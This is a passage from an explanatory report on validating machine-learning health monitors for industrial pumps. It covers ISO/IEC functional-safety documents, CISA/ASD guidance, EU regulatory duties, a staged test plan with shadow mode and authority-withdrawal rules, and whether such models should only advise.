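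Retraining causes a different problem, because the hours were recorded on the old version. A company that replaces its model every 90 days never has more than 2,160 hours on the current one, which gives a bound of about one dangerous failure a month.

### What ISO and IEC say about learned models

The main international document on learned models in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. When it was published, established functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it.

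TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around a machine that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. ISO/IEC (2024) also offer an example scheme that grades each use by its influence on safety. Applied to the reactor, it could look like this:

| What the model does | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Decides when the reactor trip acts | A1 |
| Checks the trip's own sensors but makes no automatic decisions | A2 |
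| Helps engineers develop the trip | B1 or B2 |
| Adjusts the pump's speed, which changes how often the trip has to act | C |
| Runs separately and cannot affect the trip | D |

The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D, so a monitor at level C could not use a baseline that moves a little each day. A health display doesn't automatically qualify for level D, because it can affect safety even if it has no connection to the trip. This happens if the crew tests the trip less often because the display looks reassuring.

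A second grading sorts technology by how well engineers can check it. In Class I, existing standards are enough. In Class II, they leave gaps that additional methods can fill, and in Class III nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough. The earlier straight-line formula for bearing temperature could be in Class I, because an engineer can examine each of its four numbers. Deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III. A slightly less accurate model may therefore be the better choice if it is much easier to verify.

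For Class II models, much of the proof has to come from the data. As ISO/IEC put it, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." They want developers to show four things:

- the data include every relevant situation from the hazard analysis
- the test data cover the reasonable variations of each situation
- there are enough examples, and they are diverse enough
- the model's answer stays stable when the input varies in expected ways

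For the cooling pump, the first item would require recordings of the pump running dry, and the second would require those recordings to cover several speeds and liquid temperatures.

Engineers generally can't test each protective measure in a learned model separately, as they often can in conventional software. If a developer adds recordings of dry running to the training data to correct one weakness, the retrained model may get worse at detecting worn bearings, so the company has to repeat all the tests.

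ISO/IEC accept statistical evidence, on the main condition that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in service. They prefer a sound overall design to improving the model alone. Their options include a conventional backup controller, limits on the model's output, and several models that differ in training data, sensors or development team. If the limits are too tight, for example if the program allows a pump speed of only 98 to 100 per cent, the model has almost no influence and may not be worth its cost.

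They don't treat human supervision as a reliable remedy either. Their example is a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. An operator could make the same mistake by speeding up a pump that the model had slowed for a good reason.

### The successor is still in development

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to replace TR 5469. They registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project in May 2024. Part 1 is to contain requirements, which TR 5469 lacks. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. Companies will have to use the series together with existing functional-safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508.

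In May 2026, the German standards institute's page *Artificial intelligence* still listed Part 1 as a project, and the institute listed Part 2 the same way. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft normally needs at least one more vote before publication. In August, the British standards catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's TR 5469 as current. A company designing a monitor now can use the drafts to prepare, but the requirements will probably change.

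### Advice from the security agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

In one of its examples, a fictional company wants a model that detects generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and to improve equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. False alarms must be rare, and every alarm must give operators enough context to act.

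The example is useful for planning but too vague for a safety decision. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could be much worse. The company could also reach all three business targets for reasons unrelated to the model, such as better maintenance schedules.

In their general advice, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators begin testing on dedicated equipment, continue on realistic hardware outside production, and move to the live plant only after sufficient testing. They also recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the model's performance falls too low. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because a model may respond too slowly.

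They are firmer about large language models, which can invent plausible but false information. Such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. A model could still summarise maintenance records for a technician, but it should not decide whether to trip the reactor.

The agencies also suggest training staff to check a model's output with other sensors or their own senses. For a pump, staff could measure the bearing's vibration with a portable meter before accepting or dismissing a warning.

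### Duties under EU law

Two European Union laws may turn some of this advice into legal duties. One, the Machinery Regulation, was adopted in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This rule could cover a model that stops a machine to protect people, but would normally not cover a monitor that only schedules maintenance. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model that learns before delivery and then stays fixed.

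Under the regulation, a plant owner who substantially modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard or increases a risk may take on the manufacturer's duties. Before connecting an advisory monitor to a stop command, an engineer should therefore check whether the change counts as such a modification.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need independent assessment, or a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, including water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, so a monitor that can control a waterworks pump may qualify even if its designers see it as a maintenance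 tool. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so companies need to check the amended text to see which duties apply to them and when they start.

### A validation sequence for the cooling pump

None of these documents gives a complete test plan for a health monitor, so the following sequence combines their advice with the evidence from laboratories and plants. Suppose a company has 20 similar cooling pumps and wants a model to slow a pump to as little as 80 per cent of normal speed when its bearing appears to be failing.

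The company first writes down what the model may do and what could go wrong. It confirms that the reactor can tolerate 80 per cent speed on the hottest day at full production, and raises the minimum speed if it can't. The reactor trip must have its own sensors and must work without the model.

Developers then test the model on pumps left out of training, which prevents the leakage that inflated many bearing results. They report the number of separate faults as well as the detection rate. If the model detects all six faults in the test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61 per cent. Such a result may be enough to let the model give advice, but it is weak evidence for letting it control the pump.

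Developers next test the model with disturbances. They make each sensor drift at a realistic rate, freeze its reading, interrupt the connection, and simulate thick liquid or dry running. They repeat these tests with the model connected to a simulated pump and speed controller, because slowing the pump changes the model's next inputs. ISO/IEC suggest including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This gives dangerous cases enough weight, but the average error rate no longer predicts how often the model will be wrong in service, so developers also need a separate test with the plant's normal mix of conditions.

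The model then runs for a full year in shadow mode, with its outputs recorded but unused, so that the test covers all the seasons. Shadow mode also avoids the missing-outcome problem, because the crew maintains the pumps as it would without the model. If the model would have slowed healthy pumps 10 times that year across the fleet of 20, that is one false slowdown per pump every two years. Because of chance alone, the long-run figure for the fleet could be from about 5 to 18 a year.

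Ignoring every warning for a year may be hard to justify. The company can appoint someone outside the pump crew to review only the most serious warnings, and mark those cases so that analysts don't treat them as unaffected by the warnings. Shadow mode also can't show what happens after a slowdown. Before going further, the crew should run some healthy pumps at 80 per cent speed to check the reactor's cooling and record normal vibration at that speed.

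The model can then advise operators, as the ENEOS model did for six months. For a sample of warnings, operators should record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Otherwise, their agreement may show only that they trust the model. Technicians record what they find in every bearing they inspect, including the healthy ones.

If the results are good enough, the company gives the model limited authority over one pump with a working spare. Ordinary program code enforces the output and rate limits described earlier. Before the trial starts, technicians test the reactor trip by heating its actual temperature sensor. Sending the trip a false signal instead would repeat the mistake of the rod test at Texas City.

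The company should also decide in advance when the model will lose its authority.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The model stops producing new results, or an input is outside the range covered by training | The program withdraws authority immediately |
| Two independent sensors disagree by more than an agreed amount | The program withdraws authority and calls a technician |
| A sensor has an open work order or an overdue calibration | The model stays advisory until a technician has fixed or checked the sensor |
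| The company retrains the model or changes a sensor, a pump part or the duty | The new combination goes through the tests and shadow mode again |
| Too many false slowdowns occur in a quarter | The model returns to giving advice while engineers investigate |

The last condition needs a numerical limit on false slowdowns per quarter. At 10 false slowdowns a year, the fleet would average 2.5 a quarter. If the limit is seven, a monitor that still performs as it did in shadow mode will reach it by chance in about 1.4 per cent of quarters. If the false-slowdown rate triples, the fleet will reach the limit in about 62 per cent of quarters. The rule could take six months or more to detect a serious decline, so the immediate checks on sensors and inputs are still necessary.

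When the model loses its authority, the program gradually returns the pump to full speed so that the reactor gets full cooling. The operator can still start the spare if the bearing really is failing. Only a person should be able to restore the model's authority, so that a recurring fault does not stay hidden as the fault in Buncefield's gauge did.

### Should the model only advise?

One reason to keep models advisory is that most bearings wear out over weeks or months, so a person has time to inspect the machine before anything has to happen. Keeping models advisory also limits the harm from false alarms, which are common even in the better field studies. And with so few recorded failures, a company can rarely prove that a model is reliable enough to act alone.

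Supporters of letting a model act directly argue that human review may be less reliable than it seems, since operators tend to stop questioning a model that is usually right. At night or at a remote pumping station, there may be nobody close enough to respond. A program applies the same limits every time and records what it did.

They also argue that a small, reversible action can be safer than waiting. Slowing a pump reduces the load on its bearing and gives a technician more time to arrive. If the warning is false, the plant loses some flow for an hour or two.

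A small command can have a large effect. A 20 per cent cut in cooling, for example, may be harmless in January and dangerous in July. A fixed rule may also provide most of a learned model's benefit. In Tveten and Stakkeland's study of ship motors, a plain temperature limit missed no simulated faults, though it typically gave 15 minutes' warning, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the learned monitor.

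Given these figures, whether the learned monitor needs control of the motor seems to depend on how quickly someone can respond. If an operator can respond within 30 minutes, the monitor's warning will usually arrive in time, so the monitor doesn't need control. The temperature limit can act automatically if the operator doesn't respond. If the nearest technician is two hours away, neither warning comes early enough, and letting the model reduce the load early could prevent a failure.

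Letting a learned model act directly is therefore most useful when a fault develops too quickly for people to respond and a fixed limit would react too late. The action must also be harmless when the model is wrong. The reactor's pump meets this condition only while 80 per cent flow is enough to cool the reactor. For slow bearing wear on a staffed site, the benefit seems too small to justify the extra proof.
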